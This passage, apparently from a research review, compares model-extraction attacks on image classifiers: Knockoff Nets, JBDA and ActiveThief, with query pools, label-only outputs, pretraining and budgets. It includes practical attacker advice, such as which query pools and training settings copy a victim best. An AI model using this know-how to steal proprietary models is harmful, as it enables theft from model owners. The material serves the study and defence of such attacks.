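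This may explain much of the disagreement over Caltech256, where the copy kept 0.61× of its accuracy in one study and 0.76× to 0.84× in the other. Atli and colleagues had the larger query budget, so a shortage of queries can't be the reason. At a high learning rate, training on labels that often look arbitrary may have damaged the pretrained network more than training on probabilities did. Repeating the comparison with the better settings would show how much of the loss comes from the labels themselves. Orekondy and colleagues tested reduced outputs only on Caltech256, so they have no comparable result for birds, where the loss was greatest.

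Atli and colleagues argue that receiving only labels hurts the attacker more when the victim has many classes, because a single label then leaves out more of the probability vector. The copies of the two victims with at least 200 classes did lose the most, but the pattern does not hold among the other three. The traffic-sign copy lost less than one point with 43 classes, while the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with only ten. Atli and colleagues nevertheless describe both losses as "low or zero". Traffic signs of the same class look very similar, so the substitute may need less information to recognise them.

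Other evidence suggests that labels alone can be enough to copy a classifier with few classes. Copycat CNN used only labels, and its copies reached 0.94× to 0.99× their victims' performance on tasks with at most nine classes, but the attacker sent more than three million queries.

Commercial services often return more than a single label but less than the full vector. When Atli and colleagues wrote their paper, Clarifai returned its top ten classes and Google Cloud Vision returned up to 20 from a list of more than 10,000. The team expects these limits to weaken the attack. On Caltech256, the top five of 256 classes kept 0.96× of the accuracy, so ten or twenty may be plenty for a victim of that size. Neither team tested a victim with thousands of classes.

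## How much does success depend on similar images and shared pretraining?

Orekondy and colleagues concluded that "any large diverse set of images makes for a good transfer set" because ImageNet and OpenImages worked about equally well as query pools. But both pools contain ordinary photographs of objects, animals and places, so we can't tell from this comparison how well a different kind of pool would work. The victims and substitutes also all started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and this shared pretraining may have contributed as much to the attack's success as the photographs did.

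### Overlap between pool and victim

Orekondy and colleagues measure overlap as the percentage of the victim's classes that also appear among the pool's labels, or 100 × |K ∩ Z|/|K|, where K is the set of the victim's classes and Z is the set of the pool's labels. They matched the labels by hand, counting two as a match if they mean the same thing or if the pool's label is a type of the victim's class, such as "Maltese dog" and "dog".

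| Victim | Classes | Also in ImageNet | Also in OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 108 (42%) | 114 (44%) |
| Birds | 200 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 10 (15%) | 4 (6%) |
| Retinal scans | 5 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

These figures understate how similar the images are. ImageNet has a "hummingbird" class and the bird dataset has three species of hummingbird, but Orekondy and colleagues don't count this as an overlap, because the attacker has no labels that tell the three species apart. The attacker doesn't need such labels, because the victim model labels every query and may well distinguish the species in ImageNet's hummingbird photographs.

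The number of overlapping labels also depends on who counts them. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reports no overlap between the labels of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but CIFAR-10's "dog" class would match under the rule above.

Label overlap is a poor guide to how well the attack works. Indoor scenes share more classes with ImageNet than with OpenImages, yet the OpenImages copy reached 0.93× the victim's accuracy and the ImageNet copy 0.89×. Image similarity doesn't reliably predict success either. Atli and colleagues trained a network to tell each victim's images from ImageNet photographs. It was only slightly better than guessing for everyday objects, but 99% correct for both traffic signs and retinal scans. The traffic-sign copy reached 0.97× its victim's accuracy, but the retinal copy reached only 0.75×.

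### Classes missing from the pool

Orekondy and colleagues also found that the copies were more accurate on classes that appear among the pool's labels than on classes that don't, but accuracy on the missing classes was still above 70%. The bird copy is a more extreme case, since 198 of the 200 species are missing from ImageNet's labels. Its overall accuracy was 68.0%, so even if it made no mistakes on the other two species, it must have recognised about 68% of the test images of the missing ones.

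Knockoff Nets also tested random queries from D², the pool that includes the victims' training images, while gradually reducing the pool's overlap with the victim's data. The queries worked about equally well at every level of overlap. This suggests that overlap matters little, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because random queries from D² rarely include the victim's images anyway.

### The shared starting point

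In the main experiments, the victim and the substitute start from the same pretrained network. The owner then fine-tunes the victim for its task, so the attacker has to reproduce only the changes made by fine-tuning. When the attacker draws query images from ImageNet, they also come from the dataset on which both networks were pretrained.

Jagielski and colleagues point out that many image classifiers are adapted from public pretrained models, so assuming shared pretraining is realistic for many services. But this assumption makes results hard to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues found that many attack papers don't say whether the substitute was pretrained.

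Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, found that querying with images from the victim's own dataset could not make up for missing pretraining. The victim was a pretrained ResNet-34 with 78.4% accuracy on Caltech256, and the attacker sent it 10,000 images from that dataset. A ResNet-34 substitute that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1%. With random starting weights, the same network reached 20.1% and two other ResNets did only slightly better.

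A substitute without pretraining can still become accurate if the attacker makes many more queries. Against a victim trained on ImageNet with 84.5% accuracy, a substitute with random starting weights reached 18.1% after 100,000 queries from ImageNet and 77.8% after a million.

Zhang and colleagues argue that pretrained weights help because they give the attacker knowledge of the victim itself. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the weights may have helped only by being a good starting point, whether or not the victim shared them. With ten thousand images, or about 39 per class, a deep network that starts from random weights would probably do badly even if all the labels were correct.

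### Victims trained from scratch

One way to separate these explanations is to remove the victim's pretraining and keep the attacker's. Atli and colleagues did this with two small victim networks, sending them the same 100,000 ImageNet photographs as in their main experiments.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97×) | 90.1% (0.92×) |
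| Traffic signs, 5 layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% (0.59×) | 56.2% (0.61×) |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93×) | 82.9% (0.87×) |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% (0.73×) | 64.7% (0.76×) |

The attack works much less well against the victims trained from scratch. A mismatch in architecture can't be the whole reason, because VGG-16 copied the pretrained ResNet-34 victims quite well. But the two groups of victims differed in more than pretraining. Those trained from scratch had far fewer layers, lower accuracy and a different training algorithm (Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent). They also seem to have received 32×32-pixel images, while the pretrained victims received 224×224. An ImageNet photograph loses most of its detail at the smaller size, so the victims' outputs may have given the attacker less information.

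Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They trained two ResNet-34 victims on CIFAR-10, one from scratch (93.61% accuracy) and one from ImageNet weights (97.14%). The attacker received only labels, used a pretrained ResNet-18 for the copy, and sent 45,000 images from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes. Copies of the victim trained from scratch reached 0.96× its accuracy, and copies of the pretrained victim reached 0.94×.

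Training a victim model from scratch therefore doesn't protect it from an attacker who has images of the right classes. The results of Atli and colleagues suggest that it may still protect the model from an attacker who has only unrelated photographs, but neither team tested unrelated photographs on two victims that differed only in pretraining.

Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to train the substitute the same way as the victim. When they trained a small substitute from scratch on 45,000 artificial images, it agreed with both victims trained from scratch on 68% of test images, but with the pretrained victim on only 51%. But the advice doesn't always hold. A pretrained ResNet-18 trained on the same artificial images agreed with the pretrained ResNet-34 victim on 74.0% of test images and with the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch on 77.3%.

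### Larger pretrained networks

Companies and attackers can now start from much stronger networks than ResNet-34. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) tested three sizes of vision transformer (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L), a newer type of image network. All three were pretrained on 14 million images, and the largest has 303 million parameters. The attacker sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and received only labels.

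Their results help separate the effect of good starting weights from the effect of sharing those weights with the victim. The next table compares a substitute based on ViT-L with one based on the same pretrained network as the victim. The owner had trained only the victim's last layer (linear probing).

| Victim's network | Indoor scenes, ViT-L copy | Indoor scenes, same network | Everyday objects, ViT-L copy | Everyday objects, same network |
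|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.2% | 41.9% | 46.2% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 39.6% | 45.2% | 52.4% | 44.9% |
| ViT-S | 49.7% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 61.2% |
| ViT-B | 46.8% | 51.5% | 54.7% | 61.1% |
| ViT-L | 60.5% | 58.5% | 62.9% | 61.0% |

The figures show agreement. Both copies in the last row use ViT-L, so the two-point gap between them roughly shows how much results vary between runs. For the ViT-S and ViT-B victims, agreement was 5 to 9 points higher when the copy used the victim's own network than when it used ViT-L, even though ViT-L is larger and more accurate. For the ResNet victims on everyday objects, the stronger network did better. Agreement seems to depend on both the quality of the starting weights and whether the copy shares them with the victim.

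The attack can work even when the query pool is not the pretraining data. When the victim and the substitute both used CLIP, which was pretrained on two billion captioned images instead of ImageNet, agreement was 69.7% on indoor scenes and 71.4% on everyday objects, both higher than any figure in the table.

Raj and Varma conclude that victims built on vision transformers are easier to steal. With a ViT-L substitute, agreement on CIFAR-10 was 94.28% for a ViT-L victim and 73.20% for a ResNet-18 victim. Part of this gap comes from the victims' own accuracy, which was 97.61% for ViT-L and 80.74% for ResNet-18, because mistakes are harder to copy than correct answers. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, substitutes trained on CIFAR-10 images reproduced 95% to 98% of their victims' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of the mistakes. The difference between the two types of victim largely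 disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the owner fine-tuned every layer, with agreement of 93% to 94% for the three larger ResNets, 94% for ViT-S and 91% for ViT-B.

### Why unrelated photographs can teach

A neural network turns an image into a list of features, f, which are numbers that describe its shapes and textures. The last layer turns the features into class probabilities. Suppose the owner trained only this last layer, and the attacker starts from the same public network. Both then calculate the same features for any image, and for two classes j and k the victim's probabilities satisfy

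ln(y_j/y_k) = (w_j − w_k)·f + (b_j − b_k),

where w and b are the last layer's weights and constants for each class. This is the equation that Tramèr and colleagues solved for logistic regression, with features in place of the raw input. It holds for a photograph of a kitchen just as it does for a photograph of a bird.

In an invented example with two features, a victim distinguishes wrens from sparrows, and the attacker sends three photographs without birds:

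| Photograph | Features | Victim's probability of "wren" | ln(y_wren/y_sparrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| Kitchen | (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| Lemon | (1, 1) | 0.818 | 1.5 |

Subtracting the kitchen's value from the lemon's gives a weight of 2 for the first feature, and subtracting the car's from the lemon's gives −1 for the second, which leaves a constant of 0.5. The attacker can now classify real birds exactly as the victim does. A bird with features (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1, so it is narrowly classified as a wren. If the victim had returned only the labels "wren", "sparrow" and "wren", the attacker could not have known this, because weights of 2 and −1.5 with the same constant also fit those labels but classify the bird as a sparrow.

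A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so under these ideal conditions 513 sufficiently varied photographs would reveal the entire last layer, whatever their subject. The victims in *Knockoff Nets* are harder to copy because the owner fine-tunes every layer, which changes the features. A victim trained from scratch has features quite different from the attacker's, so its outputs on photographs of kitchens may be little help in copying how it classifies birds.

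Shafran and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a classifier whose decision boundary is a straight line through the origin. If the line continues unchanged outside the region the attacker cares about, two queries anywhere are enough to find it. If the boundary has a different slope and position on each side of that region, an attacker who doesn't know where the region lies needs at least six queries. With two more changes of direction on each side, the attacker needs at least ten. Unrelated queries therefore help only to the extent that the victim model classifies them by the same rule as relevant ones.

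### Learning without pretraining

Unrelated images can work even without pretraining. Zhang and colleagues attacked a classifier of FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, without using pretrained weights. They removed all images of certain classes from the queries, then measured how many test images of those classes the copy still recognised. In a stricter version, they also removed every image that the victim gave more than a 10% probability of belonging to a removed class.

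| Classes removed, out of 10 | Recognised | Recognised, stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 16.9% |

The copy learned the missing classes from the small probabilities that the victim gave them on other images. The stricter version also removed ambiguous images, such as a shirt that looks like a coat. It shows how much of the learning came from those images, although it also left the attacker with fewer queries. With eight classes removed, only shirts and bags remained, and without the ambiguous ones the copy learned little about the other eight classes.

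Handwritten digits from MNIST, which are unrelated to clothing, gave 66.7% accuracy on the same task. White noise reached 62.6% at best, but less than 30% in seven of nine combinations of victim and substitute. Papernot and colleagues had no success with noise, but their attacker received only labels.

Research on distillation supports the idea that the images need not resemble those of the task. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024) found that even abstract patterns drawn by graphics programs can transfer a teacher's knowledge. It was important that the teacher's answers cover all classes equally and that the images provide enough information about the decision boundaries, for instance through uncertain answers. Distillation still needed the fewest examples when it used the teacher's original training data.

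### Pools that work badly

An attacker can easily choose a pool that fails these conditions. When Atli and colleagues sent retinal scans to their four other victims, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy despite pretraining, compared with 70.9% to 94.8% for ImageNet photographs. The retinal dataset is large, but its images all show much the same thing. In the equations above, the features barely differ from one image to the next, so each new answer adds very little.

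Uneven answers do less damage but still weaken some classes. The CIFAR-10 copy did poorly on horses and deer, the two rare answers. Its accuracy on deer was 84%, compared with the victim's 95%.

*Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) measured how the choice of image pool and the balance of the teacher's answers affect a student network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The student reached 40.46% with house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset and 66.94% with TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Mixing in images from the other dataset to even out the teacher's answers raised these figures to 64.90% and 70.58%. The first gain may come as much from the better photographs as from the balance. The second is stronger evidence that balance helps, because the house-number images added to TinyImageNet were poor queries on their own.

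An attacker has to use up part of the query budget before they can see which classes are short of examples. A very large budget can sometimes make up for an unsuitable pool of images. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) describes an attack that works even with images of house numbers against a CIFAR-10 victim, but it trains a network to generate new queries and needs about 8 million of them.

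### How much similar images are worth

Oliynyk and colleagues compared three image pools at equal query budgets: CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10, and artificial pictures of the same ten classes made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The victim was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and the table shows the accuracy of a copy that used a pretrained ResNet-18.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Artificial images |
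|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

A thousand images from the victim's own dataset helped the attacker more than 45,000 artificial images did, and about as much as 5,000 images from CINIC-10. All three pools show the kinds of object the victim classifies, so even fairly small differences in how the images look can make the attacker need many more queries.

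The attacker may not notice the problem, because the copies in these experiments scored at least 93% on artificial images held back for testing, far above their accuracy on real ones. With CINIC-10, the copies were instead more accurate than the attacker's own tests suggested.

Even when the pool matches the task, the choice of individual images can make a large difference. Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, estimated how much each image in a dataset contributes to the accuracy of models trained on it. They then queried a CIFAR-10 victim with either the most or the least important CIFAR-10 images. With 1,000 queries, the copy reached 53.77% accuracy using the most important images, compared with 33.29% using the least important. Both sets covered the ten classes about equally, so class balance doesn't explain the gap.

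The advantage disappeared when the queries to the same victim were celebrity faces or TinyImageNet photographs, ranked by their importance for their own tasks. An attacker therefore can't prepare one set of especially informative images and use it against every victim. The comparison also overstates the benefit of selection, because it measures the best images against the worst rather than a random sample.

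Suitable images may be hardest to find for specialised tasks such as medical imaging. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) studies an attacker who has a small query budget and receives only labels. Its method also trains the substitute on images from the attacker's pool that the victim has not labelled, and it copied medical classifiers better than earlier attacks. An attacker with a suitable medical pool can therefore benefit even from images they don't send to the victim.

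## Which method does better against the same victim?

Knockoff Nets produced a more accurate copy than JBDA in nearly every experiment that ran both against the same victim. Most of these experiments come from papers on defences or newer attacks, which used the two as established attacks for comparison.

Three papers report results for both methods on undefended victims. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tests a defence that alters the victim's probabilities. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) introduces an attack that generates its own images. *Isolation and Induction* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that trains victims to give attackers uninformative answers.

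The table identifies each paper by its year. JBDA's query count is the size of its final image set, including the seeds. FashionMNIST contains images of clothing, and SVHN contains images of house numbers. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 different classes. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, while EMNIST-Letters contains only the letters.

| Victim's task | Year | Victim's accuracy | Output | JBDA seeds → queries | JBDA copy | Knockoff pool, queries | Knockoff copy |
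|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2019 | 99.4% | Probabilities | 100 → 50,000 | 89.2% | EMNIST-Letters, 50,000 | 99.1% |
| MNIST | 2023 | 99.5% | Probabilities | 150 → 9,600 | 73.0% | EMNIST-Letters, 50,000 | 99.4% |
| MNIST | 2023 | 99.5% | Label | 150 → 9,600 | 72.8% | EMNIST-Letters, 50,000 | 98.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 2019 | 92.0% | Probabilities | 100 → 50,000 | 38.7% | EMNIST, 50,000 | 69.2% |
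| FashionMNIST | 2020 | 91.0% | Probabilities | 100 → 6,400 | 62.7% | MNIST, 60,000 | 47.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 2023 | 93.9% | Probabilities | 150 → 9,600 | 71.1% | EMNIST, 50,000 | 71.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 2023 | 93.9% | Label | 150 → 9,600 | 67.8% | EMNIST, 50,000 | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 92.0% | Probabilities | 500 → 50,000 | 28.6% | CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 92.3% | Probabilities | 100 → 6,400 | 25.1% | CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 82.6% |
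| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 94.7% | Probabilities | 150 → 9,600 | 26.2% | CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 94.7% | Label | 150 → 9,600 | 25.6% | CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2019 | 72.2% | Probabilities | 1,000 → 50,000 | 5.3% | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2023 | 76.6% | Probabilities | 150 → 9,600 | 4.8% | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2023 | 76.6% | Label | 150 → 9,600 | 4.1% | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 27.4% |
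| SVHN | 2020 | 95.3% | Probabilities | 100 → 6,400 | 17.2% | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 92.8% |
| GTSRB | 2020 | 97.4% | Probabilities | 100 → 6,400 | 12.8% | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 89.9% |
| Birds (CUBS200) | 2019 | 80.4% | Probabilities | 500 → 50,000 | 6.8% | ImageNet, 50,000 | 65.1% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech256) | 2019 | 80.0% | Probabilities | 500 → 50,000 | 12.5% | ImageNet, 50,000 | 74.6% |

Knockoff Nets did better in 16 of the 18 rows. Outside FashionMNIST, it led by 10 to 77 percentage points. Kariyappa and Qureshi also ran both attacks, on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of 17 kinds of flower. They report that JBDA's copies were less accurate, but show the accuracies only in a chart.

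### The exceptions on FashionMNIST

JBDA won twice, both times on FashionMNIST. In the first case, Kariyappa and colleagues used handwritten digits as the Knockoff pool. A hundred pictures of clothing, expanded to 6,400, taught the copy more than 60,000 digits did. The other two papers used EMNIST, which adds letters, and their Knockoff copies reached about 70%. (Training probably matters here too, since Zhang and colleagues got 66.7% from digits alone against a different FashionMNIST victim.)

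The second exception came when the victim returned only labels. The Knockoff copy lost almost 14 points and fell behind JBDA, which lost about three. Across the four victims that Guo and colleagues tested, JBDA lost at most 3.3 points without the probabilities, while Knockoff Nets lost up to 23.5. JBDA's queries are altered pictures from the victim's own task, so the label alone usually describes them well, whereas a clothing label does not describe a handwritten letter sent as a Knockoff query.

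But the size of this loss is uncertain. On CIFAR-100, JBDA's accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall further. For Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues found a loss of ten points, while Orekondy and colleagues found a loss of only 0.2 points with the same pool and budget. Orekondy's group started their substitute from pretrained weights, which may have made the labels easier to learn from.

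### Many versions of a few pictures

With 500 seeds and 50,000 queries, JBDA sends the victim about a hundred versions of each bird photograph. Every version shows the same bird, pose and background, with the pixels made slightly lighter or darker. Knockoff Nets instead sends 50,000 different photographs. These may contain few birds, but they vary in shape, texture, colour and lighting, and the copy needs to handle such variation to classify new birds.

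Kariyappa and colleagues partly blame JBDA's poor results on this close resemblance between queries and seeds. On two of their victims, JBDA did worse than random noise, which gave 77.7% accuracy on SVHN and 18.6% on GTSRB.

A small seed set can also miss whole classes. If an attacker draws n seeds at random from K equally common classes, each class has a probability of (1 − 1/K)^n of being left out. For the 150 seeds and 100 classes in Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 attack, that probability is 0.99^150, or 0.22, so about 22 classes would have no seed. The victim may give some altered images one of the missing labels, but those images won't look like typical members of the class. A small seed set is less of a problem for digits, since ten examples of a handwritten 4 cover much of the variation in how people write it.

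Lack of variety among the seeds can't explain everything, though. Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version of JBDA by Juuti and colleagues that moves each image towards the three nearest classes. They used the same seeds, budget, starting weights and training settings as for plain JBDA.

| Victim's task | Seeds per class | Plain JBDA | Towards three classes | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
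| MNIST | 10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 99.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 38.7% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 28.6% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5.3% | 39.2% | 51.9% |
| Birds | 2.5 | 6.8% | 21.5% | 65.1% |
| Everyday objects | 2 | 12.5% | 29.5% | 74.6% |

Changing the direction of the steps raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points and almost closed the gap to Knockoff Nets on both CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, probably because copies of the same image overlap less. Another version, which uses the substitute's predicted class, did better than plain JBDA on three victims and worse on the other three.

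The three-class version of Jacobian-based augmentation came within 13 points of Knockoff Nets when it had at least ten seeds per class, but was more than 43 points behind when it had about two. The number of seeds is probably one reason, but the bird and object victims also classify more detailed photographs, and their Knockoff pool was ImageNet. The first table understates how well Jacobian-based augmentation can do because it shows only the plain version.

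### Real digits against altered ones

*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, by Lee, Edwards and colleagues, tested more directly whether synthetic queries help. The attacker knew the victim's architecture and had a budget of 50,000 queries and varying numbers of real MNIST digits. The paper compared three sources of queries: the real digits, the real digits plus JBDA's altered copies, and random noise. All three attacks also used ordinary image augmentation, shifting the images slightly at random during training.

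The real digits without JBDA made the best copies. With probability vectors, 300 digits were enough for 97% agreement. With only labels, 19,200 digits gave 96%. In a preliminary test with 150 digits, Lee and colleagues found that the random shifts increased test accuracy by about 85%. The copy learned almost nothing from random noise, because the victim put most of it in a single class.

Lee and colleagues argue that JBDA's queries train the copy on wrong labels. Many of the altered digits still look like the original to a person, but the victim misclassifies them, as it does adversarial examples. These labels should be useful to an attacker who wants an exact replica, since the victim's mistakes are part of its behaviour. But test accuracy is measured on ordinary digits, and a copy trained to classify a slightly altered 3 as an 8 may also get some ordinary 3s wrong.

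This experiment shows that, at least on digits, adding JBDA's images can be worse than using only the seeds with good augmentation. It did not test Knockoff Nets, since the real images came from the victim's own task.

### Budgets and training

In the 2020 and 2023 papers, Knockoff Nets had five to nine times as many queries as JBDA, but this probably made little difference. When Orekondy and colleagues gave both attacks 50,000 queries, JBDA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 28.6%, compared with 25.1% and 26.2% in the papers with smaller budgets. Kariyappa and colleagues also found that JBDA stopped improving after six rounds.

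The difference in training is harder to dismiss. Kariyappa and colleagues trained each Knockoff copy for 100 passes over at least 50,000 images, which is at least five million images counting repeats. They trained each JBDA copy for ten passes per round, on sets that grew from 100 to 6,400 images, which is about 127,000 images, or roughly a fortieth as many.

The 2020 settings for JBDA (100 seeds, six rounds, ten passes per round and a step of 0.1) are the ones Papernot and colleagues had used against MetaMind's digit classifier. Kariyappa and Qureshi raised the number of seeds to 150 and kept the rest, as did Guo and colleagues. Settings for ten classes of digits therefore became standard for traffic signs and for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. For traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues had used 500 to 1,000 seeds and reported 60% to 71% accuracy, though their test may have been too easy.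 Kariyappa and colleagues got 12.8% with 100 seeds.

Better training might have raised JBDA's scores considerably. Juuti and colleagues got 82.9% agreement on MNIST from 100 seeds alone by tuning the training. The JBDA copy by Guo and colleagues had 150 seeds and thousands of synthetic queries but reached only 73.0% accuracy. (Agreement and accuracy are almost the same here, because the victims make so few mistakes.)

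The CIFAR-10 result in *Prediction Poisoning* looks even stranger. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a pretrained network reached 82.3% after training on the victim's labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The JBDA attacker in *Prediction Poisoning* had 500 CIFAR-10 images, pretrained weights, probability vectors and 49,500 synthetic queries, but its copy reached only 28.6%. The victims and networks differed, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 54 points. The synthetic images may have harmed the copy, or the training may have gone badly. Orekondy and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, and Atli and colleagues later got much better Knockoff copies from pretrained networks by lowering it to 0.01. Training another copy on only the 500 seed images would have helped separate these explanations, but none of the three papers reports this test.

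### Pretraining and pools

Pretraining doesn't account for Knockoff Nets' lead. Kariyappa and colleagues started every copy from random weights, and Knockoff Nets still reached 82.6% on CIFAR-10. Orekondy and colleagues either started both attacks from the same pretrained weights or used none. Pretrained weights may have helped Knockoff Nets more on birds and everyday objects, since its queries came from ImageNet and the weights were trained on ImageNet or TinyImageNet.

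The choice of pools favoured Knockoff Nets more clearly. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and style as CIFAR-10, and handwritten letters resemble handwritten digits. An attacker who knows little about the victim can't count on finding such a close match. With the one badly matched pool, digits for a clothing classifier, Knockoff Nets reached 0.52× the victim's accuracy, its worst relative result with full probabilities.

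These experiments also barely test how Knockoff Nets selects its images, so the papers in effect compare natural images with synthetic ones. The training sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 50,000 images each, so an attacker with 50,000 queries can send them all. Where the pool was larger, Orekondy and colleagues drew images at random, because the adaptive strategy had brought only marginal gains in the open world.

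The four papers' tests are also not fully independent. Kariyappa and Qureshi worked on two of the papers, Guo and colleagues followed earlier work in choosing their attacks, and the same team wrote *Prediction Poisoning* and *Knockoff Nets*. To their credit, they were the only team to include the improved versions of JBDA.

### The wrong goal for JBDA

All four papers judge the copies by test accuracy, and none measures transferability, which JBDA was designed for. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *D-ADD* that this difference in purpose is why JBDA's copies are so much less accurate than those of other attacks.

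JBDA's designers accepted low accuracy because they wanted the copy for making adversarial examples, but a copy with 5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 would probably be a poor basis for those too. JBDA may well be the better choice for this purpose on easier tasks. In the traffic-sign experiments by Juuti and colleagues, JBDA's queries gave much better targeted transferability than random colour changes did, despite lower agreement with the victim. The natural photographs used by Knockoff Nets could have the same weakness as the colour changes. Testing this would require making adversarial examples on both kinds of copy, with the same maximum change to each image.

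### What a fair comparison requires

Oliynyk and colleagues propose comparing attacks only when the attackers start with the same knowledge. Their framework has four levels of data: images like the victim's own training data, other images from the same kind of task, unrelated images, and no real images at all. It also separates attacks by whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture and whether the victim returns labels, probabilities or explanations. This gives 24 combinations. No combination has more than 11 of the 47 papers they examined, and a quarter have none.

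Under this rule, JBDA and Knockoff Nets should not be compared, because JBDA starts with images like the victim's training data and Knockoff Nets starts with unrelated ones. The rule makes sense for measuring progress, since succeeding with less knowledge is a greater achievement. But it is too strict for someone deciding how to attack or which attack to worry about. ImageNet is public, so an attacker who has a hundred suitable seeds can also use a large pool of photographs, and needs to know how to divide the query budget between the two.

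A better experiment would give every attacker the same seeds and pool. It would train one copy on the seeds alone, a second on the seeds and JBDA's images, a third on the seeds and natural photographs, and a fourth on a mixture of all three. It would start each copy from the same weights and tune them all with equal care.

Several of Oliynyk and colleagues' recommendations would also make the results easier to interpret. They ask researchers to report agreement as well as accuracy, to test each part of an attack separately, and to state whether the models were pretrained. Only 18 of the 47 papers reported whether the substitute was pretrained, and only seven reported this for the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues also distinguish the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs. JBDA's accuracy often levels off after a few thousand queries, so a comparison at 50,000 makes it look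 less efficient than it is.

### When JBDA is still a reasonable choice

JBDA does best on small, simple images when the attacker has some real examples but no suitable image pool. Small size alone isn't enough, since JBDA did very badly on SVHN and GTSRB, whose images are only 32×32 pixels in these experiments. Handwritten digits and clothing are easier because they appear in grey on a plain background, with little variation in lighting or position.

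The case for JBDA is stronger when the victim returns only labels, as the second FashionMNIST result suggests. It is also stronger when the attacker wants adversarial examples, although the evidence for that is indirect. An attacker in this position should use one of the improved versions and tune the training. They should also check whether the synthetic images help at all, by holding back some of the seeds and comparing copies trained with and without those images.

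A varied pool of natural images is the safer choice for complex photographs or tasks with hundreds of classes. Its advantage over plain JBDA is too large and consistent for flaws in these comparisons to fully explain. It is less clear how much of that advantage would remain against a well-tuned modern version of JBDA with plenty of seed images.

### Knockoff Nets as a standard attack

Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* used it in 2026, and Mei and colleagues call it a strong baseline when the pool resembles the victim's training data.

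This popularity makes results easier to reproduce, and a defence that fails against such a simple attack is inadequate. But a defence that stops Knockoff Nets may still fail against a newer attack, or against the same attack with a better pool. Researchers also use the name Knockoff Nets for quite different experiments. In the 2026 study, the queries come from the victim's own dataset, which Oliynyk and colleagues would class as original data, the same category as JBDA's seeds. The agreement measured in that study is therefore little evidence of how well the attack would work for someone who has only unrelated photographs.

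## Did later ways of choosing or making queries improve on these?

Later methods have beaten random choice from a pool of photographs, but usually by only a few percentage points. Researchers have tried picking better photographs, sending altered versions of each photograph, and generating images without a pool. Sending altered versions takes at least ten times as many queries, and generating images usually takes millions.

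### How ActiveThief picks photographs

The adaptive strategy in *Knockoff Nets* only works with a labelled pool. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, removed this requirement by using active learning. Their attacker trains a substitute on a few of the victim's answers, then uses its predictions to decide which photographs to send next. The pool was a subset of about 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and the victims returned only labels. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attack runs as follows:

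1. The attacker sends 4,000 random photographs and keeps the answers for checking the substitute during training.
2. They send another 2,000 random photographs and train a first substitute on the answers.
3. They run the substitute on every photograph they have not sent. This uses no queries.
4. They pick 1,400 of these photographs with a selection rule and send them to the victim.
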